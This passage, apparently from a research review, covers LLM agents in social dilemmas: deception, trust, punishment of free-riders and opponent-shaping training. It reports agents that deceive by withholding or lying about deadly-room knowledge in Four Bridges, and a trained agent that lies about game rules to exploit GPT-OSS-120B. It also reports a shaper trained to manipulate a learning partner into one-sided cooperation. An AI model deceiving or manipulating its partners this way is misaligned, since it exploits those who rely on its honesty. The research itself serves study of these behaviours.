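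In social deduction games such as Werewolf, agents know roughly how much deception to expect, because they know how many werewolves there are and that werewolves have to mislead others to win. In a social dilemma, an agent can choose to be honest, so the rate of deception depends on the game and the partner. Shi and colleagues' agents, for example, went against anywhere from none to nearly all of their announcements.

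In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), agents could choose whether to be honest. Four agents choose among four rooms. Each of three rooms contains food worth 2 points to an agent alone, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. An agent that enters the fourth, the death room, loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and in the basic version the others don't know that anyone does. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, took turns as the informed agent.

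The informed agent acted deceptively in 73 per cent of 392 games, with rates ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for three other models. This includes keeping quiet, which the prompt may have encouraged by telling the agent that its knowledge was secret. Most deceptive agents either proposed the death room to somebody else or withheld what they knew. Only one game was classified mainly as false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Explicit warnings from informed agents seem to have been nearly always true, so the 73 per cent figure is the wrong base rate for judging them.

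About half of the agents who received honest guidance questioned it, and 44 per cent of these entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of those who raised no doubts. The doubts may not have caused the difference, since an agent already inclined to choose a room has a reason to dispute a warning about it. Casey and colleagues checked one version of this explanation and found little support for it. Only 15 of the 237 agents had already been assigned the death room in a proposed plan, and these were less sceptical than the rest.

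Listeners had some reason to doubt a warning, because they didn't know that anyone had information, and a player could invent a danger to keep a food room for itself. When the researchers told everyone that one player knew which room was the death room, without saying who, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In games where the informed agent was honest, the share in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

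Listeners could now ask who was informed, and the informed agent had to answer honestly or lie outright. Direct false statements rose from one game to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything. Grok accounted for 28 of these. Asking questions therefore changed how often agents lied outright as well as the evidence available to listeners, which can't happen when a detector only reads finished transcripts.

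Another experiment suggests that agents judge warnings partly by their style. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make Qwen3.6-27B more honest and had it warn three Gemma 4 agents. With the first method, the warnings were longer, 4 per cent of listeners questioned them, and nobody entered the death room. With the second, the warnings were short, 37 per cent of listeners questioned them, and somebody entered in 22 per cent of games. The second model stated the danger outright in 94 per cent of games, so most of the doubts were about true warnings.

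### The cost of distrust

How much a player should doubt its partner depends on how much it loses by trusting a dishonest partner (L) and by distrusting an honest one (G). Trust is worthwhile when the chance that the partner is honest is above L/(L + G). In the trust game, an investor who is deceived ends with 0 points instead of 4, and one who is needlessly cautious ends with 6 instead of 10. L and G are both 4, so the threshold is 1/2.

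In *Four Bridges*, suppose an agent is warned that a room it could have to itself is deadly, and its alternative is to share another room with one agent. If the warning is true, the agent gets 1 point for heeding it and −1 for ignoring it. If the warning is false, the agent gets 2 points for ignoring it and an average of 1/3 of a point for heeding it, because the other room is deadly one time in three. The agent should therefore heed the warning if it is more than about 45 per cent likely to be true, so it can reasonably act on a warning that it thinks is slightly more likely to be false than true.

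An agent has more reason to trust in a repeated game, provided that it can retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, as shown earlier, grim trigger beats constant defection whenever the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above a quarter. The threshold is low because the agent loses 3 points through needless distrust but only 1 through misplaced trust. If a flagged promise has a 30 per cent chance of being honest, the agent should therefore refuse the one-off investment but still cooperate in the first round of the repeated game.

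An agent that would keep cooperating whatever its partner did would lose 5 points through misplaced trust, compared with 1 for an agent that retaliates reliably. It would therefore need to be at least 62.5 per cent sure of its partner before cooperating. Agents that retaliate reliably can manage with much weaker lie detection.

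## Do LLM agents punish free-riders, and does it help?

Withdrawing cooperation from a whole group also hurts its contributors, so contributors need a penalty that falls only on the free-rider, and someone has to give up some of their own payoff to impose it. People are often willing to do this. LLM agents have mostly given rewards instead, and there is little evidence so far that punishment makes them cooperate more.

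### What it takes to deter one free-rider

In a public goods game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every player. A player who contributes all 20 tokens gets 4.6 back from them, so free-riding leaves that player 15.4 tokens better off. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. If one player free-rides, that player ends with 47.4 and each of the six contributors ends with 27.4.

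Suppose players can then punish each other with tokens, each of which takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Five tokens remove 15, so free-riding still earns slightly more than contributing. Six remove 18, so a player who expects six tokens of punishment does better by contributing.

If one player pays all six tokens and the free-rider contributes from then on, the punisher recovers 4.6 tokens a round and is ahead after the second round. The other five contributors also gain 4.6 tokens a round, without paying for the punishment. The group loses 24 tokens (6 from the punisher and 18 from the target) and gains 12 in each round in which the target contributes, so it breaks even after two rounds. These figures assume that one punishment is enough to keep the target contributing, but a target that expects no further punishment has an incentive to free-ride again.

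The five onlookers are second-order free-riders, but sharing the cost of punishment can help. If each of the six contributors spends 1 token, each gets back more than 4 tokens in the first round in which the target contributes. Deterring the target takes all six tokens, so no contributor can safely leave the punishment to the other five. A contributor should spend its token if it is confident the other five will spend theirs, and keep it if it doubts them, so the six face something like a stag hunt. If the agreed share were 2 tokens each, any five could deter the target on their own, and each contributor would again be tempted to hold back.

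A group can also choose its punishers at random. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models groups in which a randomly chosen fraction p of the cooperators punishes the defectors. Each defector pays a fine, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total fines, so a lone punisher facing four defectors pays the equivalent of four fines. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone and successful strategies spread, if the fines and p are large enough, the only stable outcomes are that everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Cooperation wins only if more than half the population cooperates at the start. On a grid, where players meet only their neighbours, cooperators drove out defectors when each cooperator punished half the time, but defectors won when all cooperators punished every time, because punishing cost them too much.

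Chen and colleagues assume that cooperators will punish when their turn comes. Their model therefore explains how a group can bear the cost of punishment, but not why a selfish member would take a turn.

### How people punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known experiments on people, with and without a punishment stage. Contributions soon fell to very little without punishment, but when players could punish each other, contributions rose to nearly everything they had, even when they knew they would never meet again. However, average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, as Chen and colleagues point out. The hope is that a group needs few further fines once it has learned to cooperate.

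In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Participants moved to the group with sanctions over time, even if they had avoided it at first, and 93 per cent were in it by the final rounds.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that participants punished high contributors as well as free-riders, and that punishment of high contributors was more common in some societies than in others. Revenge is one explanation, since free-riders who lose tokens can guess that contributors punished them.

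### Giving LLM agents the same choice

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment for groups of seven agents running on the same model, using the payoffs from the example above. In each of 15 rounds, an agent first joins either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one, then chooses how much to contribute to a pool that only members of its institution share. Every agent also gets another 20 tokens each round, which members of the sanctioning institution can spend on punishing (1 token removes 3) or rewarding (1 token gives 1). Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if no one contributes.

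Agents see their own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone did. The program reshuffles the identifiers every round, so a punisher can't check whether its target has improved, and a target can't find out who punished it. The prompts give the agents no goal.

The last column below, calculated from the contributions, shows what each group would have earned if nobody had punished anyone. Rewards don't affect it because they only move tokens between players.

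| Players | Contribution (of 20) | In sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round | Earnings without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
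| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in final rounds | 1.66 | – | – |

The four models at the top don't use built-in reasoning, and the five below them do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort them into four patterns:

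- The four ordinary models became more cooperative over time and mostly settled in the sanctioning institution.
- o1-mini became less cooperative, left the institution and ended at zero contributions.
- o3-mini at low and medium reasoning hardly changed, and gave around 10 tokens whatever happened.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and defecting.

The last pattern is the least certain, because each of those two models played only one game, while the others played five.

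All nine models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. For the ordinary models, this is weak evidence of how willing they are to punish, because none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or less and so there were no outright free-riders to punish. The reasoning models provide better evidence. In o1-mini's groups, agents contributed 5 tokens or less 69 per cent of the time, and those who joined the sanctioning institution still rewarded more than they punished.

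Punishment reduced earnings where it occurred. Llama's groups contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's groups earned the most because their agents almost never punished. The single group running o3-mini at high reasoning contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

It is also doubtful that sanctions sustained cooperation in the cooperative groups. With the damage from each punishment token cut from 3 to 1, deterring a free-rider would have taken 16 tokens, but Llama still contributed 18.8. It contributed 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much, and changing the pool's multiplier to 1.2 or 2.5 made no difference either. Each variation was run only once, and none removed the sanctioning institution altogether, but the results look more like a habit of contributing than a response to incentives. One explanation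 it gave was that contributing everything would maximise the pool's earnings and therefore Llama's own payoff. The pool alone would not make this true, because it returns less than a quarter of each token to the contributor, but rewards from other agents could have made up the difference.

o1-mini gave a more accurate account of its incentives. In the sanction-free institution, it reasoned that nothing could make the others contribute more, so giving nothing was best. But it had chosen that institution itself. GPT-4o, which classified the agents' explanations, found a wish to avoid complexity in 27 per cent of the increasingly defecting agents' choices of institution, compared with 0.4 per cent in the increasingly cooperative groups.

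The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Li and Shirado's experiments support the main finding for models of the same period, but the contrast was weaker among CoopEval's newer models. CoopEval had no punishment option, so it can't show whether the preference for rewards has lasted.

### When the option to punish lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that an LLM adopts a level based on the type of game and keeps it, without revising its expectations as the game goes on. If so, punishment should have little effect, since it works by changing what a player expects next time.

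Teo tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every contributed token returns 0.4 to each player, so an agent that contributes nothing ends the round with 12 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20. In the punishment version, each agent can then assign up to 10 points to each other player. Each point uses 1 of the punisher's tokens and removes 3 from the punished player. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it had contributed. A positive number means agents punished high contributors more than low ones.

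| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised final contributions among people from about 3 tokens to 15, but lowered them among models of every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Models at three of the six sizes punished high contributors, and only those at the largest size clearly targeted low contributors.

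The contrast with people is less stark than it looks, because punishment had less scope to raise the models' contributions. Human contributions fall steadily without punishment, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data that Teo used, and punishment helps mainly by stopping that fall. The models' contributions rose slightly over the rounds without punishment, so there was no decline to stop. None of the six models had room for a 12-token gain, and the 7-billion-parameter model already contributed as much without punishment as people did with it.

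The size of the effect is also uncertain. Teo tried four names for the same sanction (deduction, fee, points and punishment) on four of the models. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens for "points" to 10.7 for "punishment", a larger difference than having the option to sanction made. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with "fees" than without any sanction. But in the other 15 combinations of name and model, contributions were lower than without the punishment stage, so the absence of a benefit seems fairly well supported for these models.

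Another problem is that the program reading the agents' replies recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than the data show. Teo argues that this hardly affects the results on whom they targeted. That would be true if the unreadable replies were spread evenly, but not if agents wrote longer or messier answers when they wanted to punish a free-rider. Lost punishments would also weaken any deterrent. The targeting was also unstable. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the game as a whole, which doesn't fit Teo's suggestion that the models single out the biggest contributor by reflex from the start.

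Teo found almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and giving it in the next, and concluded that the agents didn't retaliate. But they may not have been able to, because the printed prompt for the punishment decision lists what everyone contributed that round but not the punishment the agent received earlier. If the agents didn't see their punishments when choosing a contribution either, they could hardly have learned from them.

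### Writing punishment into the rules

An agent that won't punish on its own might do so if the group's rules require it. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared two ways of producing such rules, which they call a constitution. In one, six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B proposed rules every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. In the other, a search program had the same model write and revise candidate rules, scored them in simulated games, and kept the best. They tested both methods in a public goods game, a trading game and a grid world where agents gather resources.

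In the public goods game, each player has 10 tokens a round, the pool grows by half, and each token spent on punishment again removes 3 from the player punished. The search produced three rules. Every player must contribute all 10 tokens, announce that it will, and, if somebody contributed less in the previous round, spend only 1 token that round on punishing them.

With six players, a free-rider gains 7.5 tokens but loses 15 if the other five all follow the punishment rule. Each punisher pays only 1 token, and because the rule requires everyone to punish, there is no question of who should pay. The penalty still exceeds the gain as the group shrinks. With three players left, a free-rider gains 5 tokens and loses 6 if the other two punish. But the rules don't penalise a player who fails to punish, so punishment still depends on agents following the prompt.

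None of the 30 groups that deliberated proposed that agents pay to punish each other, but 29 adopted some kind of penalty, such as a 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little. This suggests that the agents were willing to have sanctions as long as somebody else administered them, which is a narrower explanation than Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people likewise preferred pooled punishment to punishing each other directly. However, no authority in the simulation carried out the deductions, so the agents' rules were not enforced.

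The comparison between search and deliberation was also uneven. Only 10 of the 30 groups played the public goods game, and the trading game had no punishment action. The search prompt explained the free-rider problem and gave the scoring formula, while the deliberation prompt asked in general terms which rules needed changing.

In the public goods game, the evolved rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines wealth and survival and subtracts conflict, compared with 0.38 for deliberation and 0.34 with no constitution. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment, but the agents can have punished very little, if at all. The conflict score was zero in every run, and the paper's appendix defines it for this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment. (The main text defines it differently, as free-riding within a team.) The agents' average productivity, which reflects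 their earnings, was 0.744, close to the 0.75 that full contribution with no punishment would give once eliminated players stop earning.

Punishment works best when the threat alone is enough, and that may be what happened here. But the punishment rule may also have had no effect, and the agents may have contributed 10 tokens because the first rule told them to. Running the game again with only the first rule would show which explanation is right.

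*Internal vs. External* also shows a danger of enforcing a fixed rule. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, the pool shrank instead of growing. If every player contributed 10 tokens, each got only 7.5 back, so they would have done better to keep their tokens. The evolved rules still required full contributions and punishment for anyone who held back. They now scored 0.48, below both deliberation (0.54) and no constitution (0.51).

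Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents vote on a norm for harvesting a shared resource and pay to punish whoever they thought had broken it. In simulations with simple rule-following agents, cooperation collapsed soon after the researchers switched punishment off. They didn't repeat this test with LLM agents, but instead removed the vote and the information about how well other agents were doing. Groups with neither survived 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Groups that started with selfish norms survived 38 rounds when they had the vote but not the information. Agreeing on a norm therefore seems to help LLM agents cooperate, but the effect of punishment on them is unknown because it was always available.

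The best evidence that punishment can help LLM agents still comes from Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, where the option to punish left groups of Claude agents with more resources but groups of Gemini agents with fewer.

### Fining the wrong player, and being fined back

Punishment deters only if free-riders receive more of it than contributors do. Suppose a free-rider faces a fine with probability h and a contributor faces the same fine by mistake with probability e. In the seven-player game, a fine of 18 tokens makes contributing worthwhile if

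18(h − e) > 15.4,

so h − e has to be above 0.86. This is possible when everyone can see the contributions, but not when agents have to guess who is free-riding. A detector that catches 70 per cent of free-riders and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of contributors gives a difference of only 0.5. The group would then need 11 punishment tokens for each accusation, removing 33. In a group where everybody contributes, false accusations would destroy an average of 8.8 tokens per player each round, out of the 12 that each gains from cooperation.

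If agents punish contributors more often than free-riders, as three of Teo's models did, h − e is negative and raising the fine makes contributing even less attractive.

Retaliation adds to the losses. If a free-rider that has lost 18 tokens spends six of its own to punish its punisher, the two punishments together destroy 48 tokens. The group would need four rounds of restored contributions to make that up, twice as many as without retaliation.

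The two studies of peer punishment in public goods games both keep punishers anonymous, so neither tests retaliation properly. Agents may still worry about it. In the increasingly cooperative groups in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, 31 per cent of the explanations for punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. This could be one reason the agents preferred rewards, and it suggests they would punish even less if their targets could identify them.

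### When rewards or exclusion do the job for less

Rewards destroy no tokens if the recipient gets 1 token for each token given. Punishing one free-rider hard enough to deter it destroys 24 tokens in the seven-player game, so rewards waste much less in a group where many players free-ride. This advantage disappears once everyone contributes, because a threat of punishment then requires no payments, while rewards have to continue. For rewards alone to make contributing worthwhile, each contributor would have to receive at least 16 tokens every round. The seven players could do this by each giving and receiving 16, but any one of them could keep its 16 tokens and still collect from the others. Rewards therefore have their own second-order free-rider problem, which recurs every round.

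Exclusion can be cheaper than either. If the six contributors could shut the free-rider out of the pool, each would immediately get 32 tokens instead of 27.4, without paying anything. The excluded player would fall from 47.4 tokens to 20 if it had no other pool to join. The others wouldn't lose anything later, because full contribution in this game gives each member 32 tokens whatever the group's size. Where larger groups achieve more per member, the contributors would lose something by excluding a player.

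Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could leave but could not expel one another. RepuNet comes closer to expulsion, since its agents could refuse to meet bad partners. But refusing a partner is easier than keeping somebody away from a shared resource. In Cleanup, for instance, players cannot reserve clean water for those who cleaned it.

Exclusion can remove contributors instead of free-riders. In Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game, an overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds. When one of six players free-rides, that player earns 22.5 tokens a round and each contributor earns 12.5, so without punishment the overseer removes a contributor.

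## Can agents be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far without further training, changing only the prompt or the rules. They can also train agents on the games themselves. Training each agent to maximise its own points usually makes it defect, and training it to maximise everyone's points makes it easy to exploit. The more successful methods train an agent to cooperate only as long as its partner does.

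### Why separate learners drift into defection

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts an agent after each batch of games so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, a player who cooperates with probability p, against a partner who cooperates with probability q, earns on average

1 − p + 2q

points a round. Ordinary RL treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, like the weather. With q fixed, every reduction in p raises the player's score, so the player learns to defect. The partner learns the same thing and reduces q. As both go from always cooperating to always defecting, each gains 1 point from its own change and loses 2 from the other's.

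Repeating the game encourages cooperation only if the partner already reciprocates. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. Cooperating loses 1 point now and gains 2r points in the next round, which are worth 1.6r with a discount factor of δ = 0.8. It therefore raises the player's total discounted score only when r is above 0.625. Two untrained neural networks choose almost at random, so r starts near zero and both learn to defect.

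Even LLMs, which have already learned human habits of cooperation from text, can become less cooperative when trained against copies of themselves. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. They also became greedy in two negotiation games, where some of the Qwen models first improved and then collapsed. The models' initial cooperation did not prevent this, perhaps because a model can cooperate often without reciprocating strongly enough to make cooperation the better choice for its partner.

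### Taking the partner's learning into account

Opponent shaping drops the assumption that the partner is fixed. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Suppose player 1's behaviour depends on adjustable settings θ₁ and player 2's on θ₂, and let V₁ be player 1's expected total reward. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. LOLA predicts the step Δθ₂ that player 2 will take when it next learns, and adds the effect of θ₁ on that step:

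∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁).

The added term is the value to player 1 of a change in player 2's behaviour, multiplied by how much player 1 can cause that change. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the term is zero, because whatever player 1 does, player 2 loses 1 point by cooperating and learns to defect at the same speed.

In the repeated game, player 1 can change its reciprocity, r, and player 2 gains 1.6r − 1 points by cooperating. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 changes this gain from −0.52 to −0.36, so player 2 still learns to defect, but more slowly. The delay helps player 1, which gains twice as much as player 2 gives up each time player 2 cooperates. An ordinary learner would lower r if its partner doesn't yet reciprocate, because returning a favour loses a point. LOLA has a reason to raise r because it takes the effect on player 2's learning into account. Once r passes 0.625, player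 2 learns to cooperate. Two LOLA learners can reach tit-for-tat this way.

LOLA is impractical for LLMs. Piche and colleagues point out that its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) add in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, relies on very noisy estimates, and accounts for only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

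### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to shape an opponent that takes less computation and doesn't require predicting how the opponent's settings will change. The method assumes that the opponent tends to choose actions with a high value (Q), which is the total reward the opponent can expect after taking the action. The assumed probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β means a stronger preference for the better action. A player can therefore influence the opponent by changing how much reward the opponent's actions lead to.

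The resulting formula uses advantages. An action's advantage for a player is how much better that player can expect to do after the action than it could expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary RL reinforces an action at time t in proportion to the learner's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] · A₂(t),

where γ discounts the past as well as the future, and A₂(t) is the other player's advantage. The bracket measures how well things have recently gone for the learner. Multiplying it by A₂(t) has the following effect on what the learner learns to do:

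| Recent rounds for the learner | Actions that help the other player | Actions that harm the other player |
|---|---|---|
| better than expected | reinforced | discouraged |
| worse than expected | discouraged | reinforced |

For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +2 for its partner. If the partner's cooperation in the last round left the learner 2 points better off than expected, and γ is 0.9, the added term is β × 0.9 × 1.8 × 2, or 3.24β. Training then favours cooperating if β is above about 0.31. If the partner's defection left the learner 2 points worse off, the added term is −3.24β, and training favours defecting more strongly than it would without the term. This pushes the learner towards something like tit-for-tat without it being told which actions count as cooperation.

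*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds one such term for every other player. But the bracket is the same in every term, since it measures how well the learner has done, not who was responsible. So if one member of a group free-rides, the formula pushes the learner to harm the contributors as well, much as withdrawing from a public goods game harms them.

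### Testing the trained models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They made two additions to keep training stable:

- They measured advantages by comparing games that began with the same random draw, so that a lucky deal didn't look like good play.
- In some games the model played against older versions of itself, which kept it from adapting only to its latest habits.

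Their main negotiation game, Trust-and-Split, gives each player a private rock, paper or scissors hand in every round. The ten coins on the table are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Two players who always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 points. If they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50. The hands and claims become public after the round, so a player can retaliate against a lie.

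The other negotiation game has hats, books and balls instead of coins. Both players know what each item is worth to the other, and they can't talk. The table shows average points per round. The always-generous agents in this game follow a fixed rule. Those in Trust-and-Split were trained to maximize the sum of both players' points, which turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game.

| First player and second player | Items, no talk | Trust-and-Split |
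|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Generous and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and generous | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Rewarding agents for everyone's points during training worked almost perfectly when all the agents were trained this way. Two such agents averaged 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split. But when one was paired with a greedy agent, it earned less than greedy agents earn with each other. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were much better protected from exploitation. Against greedy partners, they earned only about 1 point a round less than they would have by playing greedily.

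The averages for Advantage Alignment also combine two quite different results, because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff, the other six must have averaged about 119 and 46 points in the two games, roughly 93 per cent of the maximum in each. A developer could test the runs and discard the failed ones, so the averages may understate how useful the method is.

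The trained agents were robust, but they still took advantage of generous partners. They earned more when playing with generous partners than with each other, and in the game without talk they earned 31 points a round more than those partners did. Nothing in the formula discourages this, and the learner has no reason to hold back against a partner who never retaliates.

The most demanding test was to freeze an agent and train a new one to beat it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model run with little reasoning, the new agent gained an advantage after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly. Against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead.

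This is good evidence that the trained agents can withstand an ordinary learner. It doesn't show that Advantage Alignment makes a small model stronger than a large one in general, because GPT-OSS-120B had no training in the game and little time to think. The method also failed to transfer to Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, as all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the two negotiation games, where what to copy is less obvious.

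The algorithm needs the other player's rewards to calculate A₂ during training, though the trained agent plays using only what it can see. A single developer can provide those rewards by training copies of its own model, but rival companies would be unlikely to share theirs.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

The same idea can also be used to exploit other agents. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B, another small model, to shape a second copy that learned in the ordinary way. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games and was rewarded for its total over all five. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could track how the other copy's behaviour changed between games. Unlike LOLA, the shaper didn't need a formula for how its opponent learned,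 because it discovered by trial and error which behaviour made the opponent more profitable to play against.

The table shows average points per round after both agents had finished training. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation to make it the shaper's highest possible payoff.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
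|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Altered prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected. The partner could have earned 1 point a round by defecting, so this is worse than the extortion described earlier, where giving in was at least the partner's best reply. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. Partners that defected more at the start needed encouragement for longer, but they ended up in the same position.

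Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce this effect, so the longer-term goal seems essential. Because both agents had stopped learning before the final test, the result doesn't show how long the partner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

In the stag hunt, a shaper pursuing its own reward also helped its partner. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's behavior depends heavily on the exact reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' points, but rejected this because the shaper would then do best to cooperate even while its partner defected. The reward they used makes mutual cooperation the best outcome but leaves being exploited as bad as before, so the shaper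 still has a reason to withhold cooperation until its partner reciprocates.

These results suggest that frozen models and learning models have different weaknesses. A frozen model can't be shaped, but an opponent can train against it and find its mistakes, as happened to GPT-OSS-120B. A model that keeps learning might correct such mistakes, but a patient opponent can influence what it learns. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy opponents and ordinary learners, so their tests don't show how an Advantage Alignment agent that was still learning would cope with a shaper.

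### Learning to reciprocate over many steps

Well before LLM agents existed, researchers were training agents to reciprocate in sequential social dilemmas, where cooperation takes a series of actions rather than a single move. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network together. An "innovator" learned only from its own rewards. "Imitators" learned from their own rewards too, but with a penalty proportional to the squared difference between their niceness and the innovator's. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned in the game Cleanup. In the other, an imitator learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future rewards.

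With four imitators in Cleanup, the selfish innovator learned to clean. It went to the water from time to time, and several imitators joined it. It no longer gained from free-riding, because the imitators soon free-rode too and the apples ran out. When the researchers then grouped several copies of this innovator without imitators and let them keep learning, cleaning quickly declined. The innovator had learned to respond to its partners' reciprocity, so its cooperation didn't last without it.

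In a simpler two-player game, the imitators, which match by degrees, did less well than an older method that switched between two policies, one trained for the players' joint reward and one for the agent's own. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the sharper response was easier for a selfish agent to learn from.

The agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) also switches between a kind policy and a hostile one, but without access to its partner's rewards. It learns the value of actions to itself and predicts how its partner will respond to each one. It then swaps the two roles in its own value estimates to approximate what the partner stands to gain. Adding this estimate to its own value produces the kind policy, and subtracting it produces the hostile one. The swap works only if both players have the same actions and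 rank outcomes similarly.

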